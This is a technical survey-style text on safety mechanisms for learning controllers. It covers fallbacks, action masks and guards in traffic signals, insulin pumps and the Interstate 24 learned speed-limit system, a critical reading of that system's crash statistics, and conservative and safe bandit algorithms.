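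In 10,000 simulated runs, the fallback took over in 456. While the fallback was in control, the software retrained the policy, penalising the actions that had triggered the switch. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained policies without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unsafe choice from 100 to 8 and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The fallback and the switching rule did not change, so online learning improved the policy without weakening the guarantee.

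Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so the fallback can be a neural network.

Aircraft already use an automatic takeover of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before a collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up. The same check could guard against a learned policy's failures as well as a pilot's.

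### A traffic signal

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built an action mask for a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany. The policy chooses among eight phases rather than switching individual lamps. Each phase is a fixed combination of red and green signals that traffic engineers consider compatible. The mask applies timing and transition rules. A phase with a pedestrian green must last at least 10 seconds to give people time to cross. Before switching from east–west to north–south traffic, the signal must show red in every direction for more than 6 seconds so that vehicles can clear the junction. Each phase also has a maximum duration.

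Suppose east–west traffic has a green light, and the policy gives a 50% probability to switching directly to north–south, 30% to staying and 20% to all-red. The mask sets the first probability to zero. Rescaling the others gives 60% for staying and 40% for all-red.

Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, enforce a similar rule with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. The lights for a pair of lanes need a "safe" token to turn green and return it when they turn red. There is only one such token, so two pairs can never be green at the same time.

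Masks and Petri nets are software, so they cannot prevent a wiring fault from lighting the wrong lamp. Signal cabinets in North America therefore contain a conflict monitor, a separate electronic unit that reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of greens that may be on together. If two conflicting greens are on, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing, usually red in every direction, so drivers stop and take turns. The monitor protects people only if technicians have entered the right list for the junction.

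Müller and Sabatelli compared the mask with a safety guard that replaced forbidden phases after the policy had chosen them. They trained five policies with each. Two trained with the guard got stuck at poor performance, but none trained with the mask did. Averaged over the five, queues were 63.2 metres long with the guard and 51.7 with the mask. However, pedestrians waited longer with the mask, 18.1 seconds against 13.9. The reward gave vehicle waiting four times the weight of pedestrian waiting, and the mask's rules did not limit how long pedestrians could wait. Adding a rule meant to spare drivers abrupt phase changes cut the pedestrian wait to 14.2 seconds and lengthened queues to 54.0 metres.

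Müller and Sabatelli did not count collisions, and some of their signal phases contain a known danger. In the east–west phase, drivers turning left must give way to oncoming traffic, which also has a green light. A conflict monitor would also accept this combination.

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) addresses unsafe left turns with a guard that applies rules from a US federal manual, such as prohibiting an unprotected left turn when oncoming traffic is faster than 45 miles per hour. When the policy proposes an unsafe left turn, the guard turns that signal red. The team made simulated drivers more likely to ignore other vehicles so that there would be enough collisions to count. The results can therefore be used to compare controllers, but not to predict collision rates on real roads.

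The guard reduced collisions by 94% at an invented junction and by 86% at a model of a real one in Cologne. In another test at the invented junction, collisions per run averaged 24.5 under a learned policy without safety rules, 7.0 under fixed signal timings and 0.2 under a guarded policy. The guarded policy's average delay was 55% higher than that of the policy without safety rules, but 39% lower than with fixed timings.

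Adding a safety penalty to the reward instead of using a guard produced no collisions in ten runs. This does not show that a penalty is safer than a guard, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3 per run. The penalty also does not guarantee that the policy will obey the rules in unfamiliar traffic.

### Learned signals on real streets

Müller and Sabatelli planned to deploy their controller in Lemgo. Like Chen and colleagues, they wrote in 2022 that no traffic signal controlled by reinforcement learning had yet run in the field, and *GuideLight* (2024) repeated this. VivaCity's signals in Greater Manchester appear to be a counterexample. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network for one junction there and reported that the work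 had "since been deployed to manage real traffic".

Three of the four researchers worked for VivaCity, but public bodies confirm that the company's signals operated on the streets. Connecting Cambridgeshire also lists a trial at one junction in Peterborough, although it describes the method only as machine learning. Traffic Technology Today reported a plan to reach 20 junctions in Manchester by the end of 2021, but the later count was 15. The published results do not show whether the learned signals changed the number of collisions.

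In the simulation of the Manchester junction, the policy could only request a stage, which is a set of compatible green signals. A conventional signal controller carried out the request subject to its own minimum green times, clearance times and permitted transitions. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left accident avoidance out of the reward because the controller already handled it. But the controller did not ensure short waits. With the same safety limits in place, the average wait in heavy traffic ranged from 14.3 to 29.2 seconds depending on the reward.

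Two systems introduced in Beijing also limit what the software can change. One lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds during congestion at 19 junctions in Haidian district, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Average speeds rose by about 21% at 13 of these junctions. The other, from the mapping company Amap, sends timing suggestions to the traffic police for nearly 100 junctions. Vehicles there spent 19.4% less time stopped, according to Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026). Neither report mentions reinforcement learning, so these results are not evidence about signals that use it.

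### Limits on automated insulin doses

Clinical systems can use similar limits. An automated insulin system, for example, reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. A guard can cap each dose and automatically suspend delivery when it predicts low blood sugar.

Control-IQ, an automated insulin-dosing system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2019, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and suspends background insulin if the prediction is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. It can give automatic correction doses of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. Its controller uses a prediction model and dosing rules designed by engineers, not a reinforcement-learning policy.

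Brown and colleagues reported a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ, with 168 participants, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. Because the trial tested the whole system, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the limits. It also provides no evidence about learned dosing.

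Phan and colleagues tested a learned insulin controller in simulation. Their fallback switches the pump off, because delivered insulin cannot be taken back. The fallback takes over when the controller's proposed dose would lead to an unsafe state, meaning one in which glucose could fall below 4 millimoles per litre even with the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the controller, and without the fallback it reached an unsafe state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining during operation, it did so in none. However, this safety condition covers only low glucose. People with type 1 diabetes who go too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, so switching off the pump is safe only for a limited time.

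### How these safeguards fail

A guard can approve a dangerous action because a sensor reading is wrong. Phan and colleagues' rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed and starts braking 0.41 metres from an obstacle. If a sensor overstates the distance by more than 0.21 metres, the rover can hit the obstacle even though the guard approved every action. A second sensor helps if it does not share the fault. Conflict monitors in traffic signals have this advantage because they read the lamp voltages instead of relying on the vehicle detectors.

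The rules may also omit a hazard. Du and colleagues expected their guard to prevent every collision, but some occurred around the yellow phase. In one case, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, conflicting traffic hit a car that had entered on yellow and was still in the junction when the signal turned red. The guard's rules covered left turns but not the timing of yellow lights. More training would not make the guard check for this, so someone has to identify the hazard and add a rule.

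Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the machine's physical limits can leave a barrier filter with no action that meets its safety condition. They derive tests that engineers can use to find such cases in advance for one class of systems. For those that remain, designers need to specify a last resort, such as maximum braking.

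*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training a policy with a guard "always runs the risk of forming dependence" on the guard. Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum while a filter replaced every unsafe action with a safe one. Without the filter, these policies made an unsafe choice in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Policies that were penalized for each unsafe choice made none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

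Alshiekh and colleagues accept such dependence and require the shield to stay on after training. This is reasonable if the shield is very reliable, but a policy that has never learned to avoid danger becomes hazardous as soon as the shield fails. Good performance with the guard on can also hide a weak policy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the guard overrode one version of a pendulum controller on 80.6% of steps, so a conventional controller was controlling the pendulum most of the time. Developers can detect this by recording how often the guard intervenes and by testing the policy without it in simulation.

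Finally, actions that are each permitted can add up to harm. In Cabrejas Egea and colleagues' simulation, the policy could extend a green light by 0.6 seconds any number of times. A hundred extensions add a minute to the wait on the side road, and a rule that checks each extension separately would allow all of them. Müller and Sabatelli's maximum phase duration prevents this. Insulin dosing has the same problem. If a guard allows 2 units an hour and each dose acts for about four hours, up to 8 units can be active at once, so the limit also has to count insulin from earlier doses.

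Limits at a single junction also cannot stop congestion from moving to the next one. A guard at the first junction would not detect the resulting queue, because it forms outside the area the guard monitors. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) acknowledges the risk of displaced congestion for its own controller.

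## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24, from simulator to road

The speed-limit system on Interstate 24 constrains a frozen policy with an action mask and three safety guards. It covers 17 miles between Nashville and Murfreesboro, a stretch that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and often has stop-and-go traffic. A driver at full speed may reach the back of a queue with little warning, so overhead signs lower the limit in steps, for example from 60 to 50, 40 and then 30 miles per hour (mph). Drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*.

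The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) switched the signs on in June 2023. Conventional rules set the limits until the learned policy took over on 8 March 2024.

### Training and testing in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues treat each sign as a separate agent, but all the agents share one policy. For each sign, the policy receives the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) at the sign's own radar sensor, the same two readings for the next sign upstream, and the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. It then selects 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It starts with the sign furthest downstream and works upstream, so each choice can take account of the limit that drivers will see next.

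The reward has three weighted parts, which penalise high limits in congestion, encourage a gradual step-down before a queue, and encourage high limits when the road is clear. None of them measures crashes. The policy learned to post limits that its designers expected to be safe, but only data from the road could show whether crashes would fall.

The team trained the policy in TransModeler, a program that simulates individual vehicles. The training road was seven miles long, with eight signs half a mile apart upstream of a busy on-ramp. For the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the road, enough to create a queue. The flow then halved and the queue eased. The team expected low compliance, so only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, though drivers who obey also slow those behind them.

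The team then tested the policy on a model of the full westbound road with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and different compliance rates. Because all signs share one policy, moving from eight signs to 34 required no retraining. Traffic flowed better than under a conventional algorithm, and speeds varied less.

The simulator still differed from the road. Its sensors reported once a minute, while the real ones report every 30 seconds. To measure the overall gap, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten days. They compared the sets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The simulation runs closely resembled one another, the real days varied more from one to the next, and the largest distances were between simulated and real data. Ten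 more runs of the same simulator would therefore have added little evidence about the road.

### Shadow running and release

Before release, the team ran the policy in shadow mode on live sensor data. If the results looked wrong, they revised the mask or guards and tried again. The live data included noisy readings, missing values and real crashes, but the test could not show how drivers would respond to the policy's speed limits. In deployment, a lower limit may slow traffic, which then affects the policy's next decision. Before release, the team could test this feedback loop only in the simulator, with assumed compliance rates.

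Each new version of the software now first runs in shadow mode for about a month at Vanderbilt University, where much of the team works. Engineers then connect it to the traffic control centre's software and go through a checklist of responses. If it passes this acceptance test, they install it on the live system. Vanderbilt also keeps a copy of the live system running to help engineers find faults quickly. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process.

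The sequence limits the risk from software faults, but the policy took control of all 67 signs on the same day. Starting with one direction would have exposed fewer drivers to an unexpected problem and left the other direction for comparison.

Castro and Barbour (2025) write in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios". Zhang and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, describe a policy learned in simulation but no mechanism for updating it on the road, which implies that the policy does not change between releases. Engineers do refine the surrounding algorithm, so results from one release may not apply fully to the next.

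### The mask and the three guards

The software first fills in missing sensor readings by interpolation. It then applies the mask, which enforces a federal limit of 10 mph on the drop between consecutive signs in a slowdown. If $d$ is the limit at the next sign downstream, the policy may choose only from

$$A_{\text{allowed}}=\{a\in\{30,40,50,60,70\}: a\le d+10\}$$

If the next sign shows 40 mph, this one may show 30, 40 or 50. The rule does not restrict increases, so a sign showing 30 may come just before one showing 70. Because no sign shows less than 30, the mask always leaves at least two choices.

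The first guard, speed matching, keeps the limit close to the actual traffic speed $v$. TDOT wanted limits that it could easily explain to drivers. With $a$ as the policy's choice and $o$ as the occupancy, the guard calculates

$$V=\begin{cases}\max\big(30,\min(d+10,\,f(v),\,70)\big) & \text{if } a=30\\ \max\big(30,\min(f(v),\,70)\big) & \text{if } a=70 \text{ and } o\ge o^{*}\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

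Here $f(v)$ rounds the speed up to a multiple of 10, and $o^{*}$ is a threshold for heavy traffic. If the next sign shows 40, traffic is moving at 47 mph, and the policy chooses 30, the guard raises the limit to 50. If the next sign shows 30 and traffic is moving at 65 mph, the guard raises a choice of 30 only to 40. Without the term $d+10$, raising a limit could break the mask's rule.

The second guard applies the maximum limit for each location, which is 70 mph at most signs but 65 or 55 at some. Operators can also set a lower maximum, for example during construction:

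$$V'=\min(V,V_{\max})$$

The third guard removes isolated jumps, where one sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours. It replaces the middle value with the higher of the two neighbouring limits:

$$V''=\max(V'_{\text{upstream}},V'_{\text{downstream}})$$

Drivers who would have passed signs showing 30, 60 and 50 instead see 30, 50 and 50. In their first paper on the deployment, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the middle limit is replaced by the lower of its two neighbours, which would produce 30, 30 and 50. The later paper covers a longer period of operation, but the discrepancy matters to anyone checking the installed software against its specification.

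### When a later guard undoes an earlier rule

The mask applies while the policy is choosing limits, but the maximum-limit guard runs only after it has chosen them all. Suppose traffic is light and two consecutive signs both show 70, but the downstream one has a maximum of 55.

| After this step | Upstream sign | Downstream sign | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and speed matching | 70 | 70 | 0 |
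| Maximum limit | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Removal of isolated jumps, if the sign before these shows 70 | 70 | 55 | 15 |

The final drop of 15 mph exceeds the 10 mph limit the mask was supposed to guarantee. The third guard does not correct it, because the upstream sign is no higher than the one before it. Applying the maximum to the downstream sign before choosing the upstream limit would prevent this, because the mask would then use 55 mph as its input and allow at most 60 mph.

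Drivers may not have seen such a drop, since a sign with a maximum of 65 between the two would divide it into smaller steps. The federal rule applies to signs that warn of a slowdown, so it may not cover a permanent change of limit. The control centre's software also checks the constraints again before it posts anything, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain what happens if that check fails. The safest response is not obvious, because keeping the old limits could suppress a warning about a new queue.

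### How often the policy's choice stood

Zhang and colleagues analysed about 34 million decisions from the first six months. They counted how often the policy's choice reached the road unchanged by any of the three guards.

| Signs and times | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Without specially capped signs, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
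| Without specially capped signs, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Most of the corrections came from signs with a maximum below 70. The policy had trained on identical signs, so on a clear road it kept choosing 70, which the guard then lowered. These corrections are predictable and are a poor indicator of danger.

The peak-hour figures are more informative, because choosing 70 mph on an empty road at night is easy. At the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even at the ordinary signs. Each sign gets 120 decisions an hour, so that is about 16 corrections per sign per hour, most of them made by speed matching.

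The table counts masked choices as the policy's own. If the policy's top choice was 70 mph but the mask limited it to 50, the 50 appears as a decision that stood. The figures therefore cannot show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

The high percentages also don't measure how good the decisions were. If every sign showed 40 on an empty road, the mask and all three guards would accept it, because speed matching changes only choices of 30 and 70. The percentages are therefore weak support for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the policy coped well with the gap between simulator and road. The developers' one-year statement, CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, goes further and describes the system as having "98% effectiveness".

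### Warnings about slow traffic

A better test is whether drivers received a warning before they reached slow traffic. A four-mile stretch of the road has 276 high-definition cameras that track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data to reconstruct the speeds drivers would have experienced on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30 mph. A 30 mph warning was false if the vehicle then stayed above 40 mph.

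| Controller | Data used to choose limits | Data used for evaluation | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

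The learned policy missed about one slowdown in nine, compared with one in four for the rule-based system. This is the strongest evidence that learning improved the signs. But the rule-based system was running in shadow mode, without controlling the signs, so the comparison cannot include any effect it would have had on traffic. A sign showing 40 mph also counted as a miss, although it gave drivers some warning.

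With radar data alone, the evaluators would have reported 98% accuracy. The radar averages away short slowdowns, so the policy does not react to them and an evaluation on the same data does not count them. Frost and colleagues' insulin simulations had a similar problem because they trained and evaluated policies on the same distorted records. Giving the policy camera data cut its misses from 11.4% to 6.0%, which suggests that nearly half of them came from the sensor data. Changing the guards would not recover those missed warnings.

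The learned policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. The team identified 546 such events by hand in the first half of 2024, including some from the period of shadow running. The policy responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based system. When the control centre logged an event, it did so more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as a cue to check nearby cameras.

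### The 26% reduction in crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live with the year after. They counted a sign as active when it showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
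|---|---|---|---|
| Where signs were, or would have been, active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Elsewhere | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% is the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, so it is not the percentage by which crashes fell. If crashes near active signs had also risen by 12%, there would have been about 20.7 a month, and the actual 15.8 is 24% below that. The 24% figure assumes that both groups of crashes would have followed the same trend without the signs. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 6%.

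The division of crashes into those near active signs and all others may also be unreliable. Crashes near active signs fell by 2.6 a month, while other crashes rose by 2.9. If the reconstruction labelled too many signs as active in the earlier year, crashes would appear to move from the first group to the second even if the signs prevented none. The fall near active signs, from about 221 crashes to 190 over a full year, could also be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, the true change could range from a 29% fall to a 4% rise.

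The comparison provides even less evidence about the learned policy, which was in control for only 104 of the 366 days in the second year. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes.

### Later evaluations

Castro and Barbour separate the periods before and after the learned policy took over. They compare each with the average for the same months in earlier years.

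| Period | What was in use | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Signs, before the decision-support system | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 (−17%) | 6 to 4 |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Rule-based decision support | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 (0%) | 14 to 17 |
| March to December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) | 27 to 30 |

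The learned policy looks much better than the rules it replaced, but the fall in crashes once the decision-support system was in use may have had another cause. Crashes had already fallen by a similar proportion in the first summer, before the system was in use. The periods compared also cover different seasons. There were too few serious injuries to show a trend.

Crash records are incomplete as well. Over about five months, the control centre recorded only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the database of police reports contained 45%. More than a third appeared in neither. A change in reporting could therefore be mistaken for a change in safety.

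Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, monitored the road until June 2025 and reported less encouraging figures. They count a crash as secondary if an earlier crash or its queue led to it.

| July to June | All crashes | Secondary crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1,502 | 116 |
| 2022–23 | 1,468 | 97 |
| 2023–24 | 1,503 | 78 |
| 2024–25 | 1,543 | 96 |

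Zhang and colleagues reported a 50% fall in secondary crashes in the first year. Gu and Han found a fall of about 20% that same year, but the number returned almost to its earlier level in 2024–25, the first full year under the learned policy. Traffic was also heavier by then, so the rebound does not show that the policy made the road less safe.

Gu and Han allowed for such trends by using other Nashville highways to predict how many crashes would have occurred without the signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14% below the predicted 1,314. They also report an 18.1% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.32, which would be an increase. A count of 24 would give the reported reduction, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

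Their study evaluates the signs as a whole and dates the AI system to late summer 2025, more than a year after Zhang and colleagues say it took control, so the study cannot isolate the effect of learning. Other changes to the corridor between 2018 and 2025 also complicate the comparison. USDOT (2026) lists longer ramps, emergency pull-offs and new traffic signals among them.

Variable speed limits have also coincided with fewer crashes elsewhere. USDOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports reductions of 22% in fatal and injury crash rates and 9% in rear-end crash rates in Virginia. The Tennessee signs probably prevented some rear-end crashes, but this does not mean a learned policy prevented more than good fixed rules would have.

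Any safety gain may have come with longer delays. Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suspect the signs' cautious settings contributed, although traffic also grew. Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, particularly among morning commuters heading into Nashville, and Gu and Han recommend more enforcement.

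Castro and Barbour explain that TDOT did not want to switch the system off for an experiment because drivers would lose its possible benefits. It could instead alternate between the rule-based and learned systems, for example every week, so that drivers always had working signs. With about 1,500 crashes a year, such a trial would need roughly two years for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crashes, and about eight years for a 5% difference. Differences in warning accuracy can be detected in weeks, which makes this measure useful for comparing new releases, but it cannot replace crash data.

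### Status and planned changes

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the learned system was still operating. According to Gu and Han, by October 2025 TDOT had completed the first two phases of the wider corridor project, including the signs, and was still designing a third, which includes ramp meters.

On 30 September 2026, TDOT and a private partner reached commercial close on a $24.8 billion agreement for new lanes on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, according to The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026). Construction would bring temporary speed limits and unfamiliar bottlenecks, and the new lanes could change where queues form. The frozen policy was trained on a simulated four-lane road with one on-ramp, so engineers would need to repeat the simulation tests and shadow running for the new layout.

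## Limiting losses while a bandit learns, with traffic routing as the example

The Interstate 24 policy explored only in a simulator, but a bandit that learns in use has to try actions with uncertain outcomes on real people. Designers can cap the total loss from these trials, cap the expected loss on each decision, or start the learner with actions they already believe to be safe and let it extend that set in small steps.

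Suppose a navigation service sends drivers along a usual route that gets them there on time on 80% of trips. A new route has opened, and the service has no information about it. The reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

### A budget for the total loss

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the learner's expected total reward to stay above a fixed share of the baseline's:

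$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\quad\text{for every } t$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean reward of the baseline action, $\mu_{a_s}$ is the mean reward of the action taken at decision $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share that the designers are willing to lose. With high probability, the condition holds after every decision and not only at the end. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through four steps each time:

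1. It calculates a confidence interval for the mean reward of each action.
2. It picks as its candidate the action with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could plausibly be best.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all the actions taken so far and of the candidate.
4. If this cautious total meets the condition, it takes the candidate. Otherwise it takes the baseline action, which adds to the budget for later trials.

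With $\alpha$ at 5%, the navigation service must keep its expected on-time rate at or above $0.95\times0.80=76\%$. It knows nothing about the new route, so it has to allow for the possibility that every trial arrives late. After $n$ uses of the old route and $k$ trials of the new one, the condition is

$$0.8n\ge0.76(n+k)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge19k$$

The service can therefore try the new route once for every 19 uses of the old one.

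The allowance grows as results come in. If the lower bound on the new route's on-time rate is $\lambda$, each trial is sure to contribute at least $\lambda$ to the total, and the condition becomes

$$0.8n+\lambda k\ge0.76(n+k)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{0.76-\lambda}{0.04}\,k$$

Suppose 90% of the trials arrive on time. The table uses a simple confidence interval from Wu and colleagues' paper, adapted to outcomes that are either on time or late. This gives $\lambda=0.9-\sqrt{\ln(k^3/0.05)/(2k)}$, or zero if this is negative.

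| Trials of the new route | Lower bound on its on-time rate | Uses of the old route needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19 |
| 20 | 35% | 204 |
| 50 | 52% | 305 |
| 100 | 61% | 375 |
| 200 | 68% | 387 |
| 400 | 74% | 219 |
| 600 | 76% | 0 |

The total in the last column never exceeds about 400. Once the old route has carried that many trips, the service can send every driver on the new route, as long as the results stay this good.

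If the new route is on time only 60% of the time, its upper bound drops below 80% after about 240 trials and the algorithm stops choosing it. By then the trials have caused about 50 extra late arrivals, spread over about 2,400 trips.

### The price in regret

When the new route is better, caution makes more trips late. Each of the 400 trips on the old route is 10 percentage points less likely to arrive on time, so the budget results in about 40 fewer on-time arrivals. An ordinary bandit would have avoided this loss by taking the new route from the start.

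For $K$ alternatives to the baseline and $T$ decisions, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{TKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The first term is what an ordinary bandit pays to learn. The second is the price of the budget, and halving $\alpha$ roughly doubles it. Because this price is added to the regret and barely grows with $T$, it matters less and less in a system that runs for years.

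A simpler approach is to use only the baseline until the budget can cover the worst regret an ordinary bandit might incur. This *multiplies* the regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 25 in the routing example. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can stay within the budget with much less regret than theirs.

### What the budget permits

Like regret, the budget is a total, so good results for many people can offset a very bad result for one. In the routing example, a trial that strands a driver for two hours counts as one late arrival, the same as a trial that ends a minute late. A reward based on minutes of delay would distinguish the two, but 120 drivers who each arrived a minute early could still offset the stranded driver's delay.

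The service can also save up its budget. After using the old route 1,900 times, it may run 100 trials in a row, and the condition allows it to run them all during one snowstorm or on the same few commuters.

The condition applies to expected reward, but actual results vary by chance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the idea to sequences of decisions, warns that an algorithm can satisfy such a condition and still perform poorly in practice. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the reward actually received, but assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward. That assumption fails if the usual route is late one time in five. Over 100 trips on that route, with no exploration, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 76 arrive on time.

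### A limit on every decision

A stricter rule applies the limit to each decision, so that earlier successes cannot offset a later loss. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require the expected reward of every action to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. In the routing example, the service could not try the new route until it was confident that the route's on-time rate was at least 76%. With no information about the route, it could never try it, so the service needs some way to learn about one action from the results of another.

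Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assume a linear relationship. A list of numbers $x_t$ describes each action, and the learner must satisfy

$$\mu^{\top}Bx_t\le c\quad\text{for every } t$$

The learner knows the limit $c$ and the matrix $B$ but not the weights $\mu$. The same weights determine the loss it observes after each action, so every observation also provides information about which actions are safe.

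A simplified case with a single weight shows how the safe range grows. Suppose a service diverts $x$ vehicles a minute along a side street, and each one adds $\mu$ seconds to every journey there. The city allows at most 30 seconds of extra delay. Engineers don't know $\mu$, but they are sure it is no more than 10, so up to 3 vehicles a minute must be safe. Trials within this range narrow the estimate of $\mu$ to between 2 and 5. The service still has to plan for the worst plausible value, which is now 5, so it can divert up to 6 vehicles a minute. If the true value is 3, up to 10 vehicles a minute would be safe.

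The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, does this in two phases. It first picks actions at random from a small set that is safe for every value of $\mu$ the engineers consider possible. Then it calculates a confidence region for $\mu$ and allows only actions that meet the limit for every value in that region. Of these, it picks the one with the lowest loss under the region's most favourable value of $\mu$.

How much regret the safety limit adds depends on how close the best safe action is to the limit. If there is a gap between them and the learner knows its size, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without a safety limit. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, or the learner doesn't know the gap, the guarantee weakens to about $T^{2/3}$, because any remaining uncertainty about $\mu$ rules out actions right at the limit. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the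 two rates give regret of 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the gap makes the random phase about four times as long.

This limit protects individuals better than a total budget does, but it also applies only to expected values. A diversion with an expected delay of 29 seconds would pass, even though the delay could be several minutes on a bad morning.

### A growing set of safe actions

SafeOpt, an algorithm from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, replaces the linear assumption with a weaker one, that similar actions have similar effects. Designers supply a safety threshold $h$, at least one action that they know to be safe, and a number $L$ that limits how much the result can change between neighbouring actions. After each trial, the algorithm updates the set of actions it treats as safe:

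$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x' : \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\}$$

Here $\ell_t(x)$ is the lower confidence bound for action $x$, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two actions. Suppose the threshold is 5, a known setting scores at least 8, and the score can fall by at most 1.5 per step. Any setting within two steps must score at least 5. If the algorithm tries one of these and finds that it scores at least 6.5, it can then try a setting one step beyond it.

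SafeOpt narrows the safe set to actions that might be the best or might reveal more safe actions, then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. If the assumptions hold, then with high probability every action it tries is safe and it eventually finds one close to the best it can reach. However, it cannot reach actions that lie beyond an unsafe region, even if they are better.

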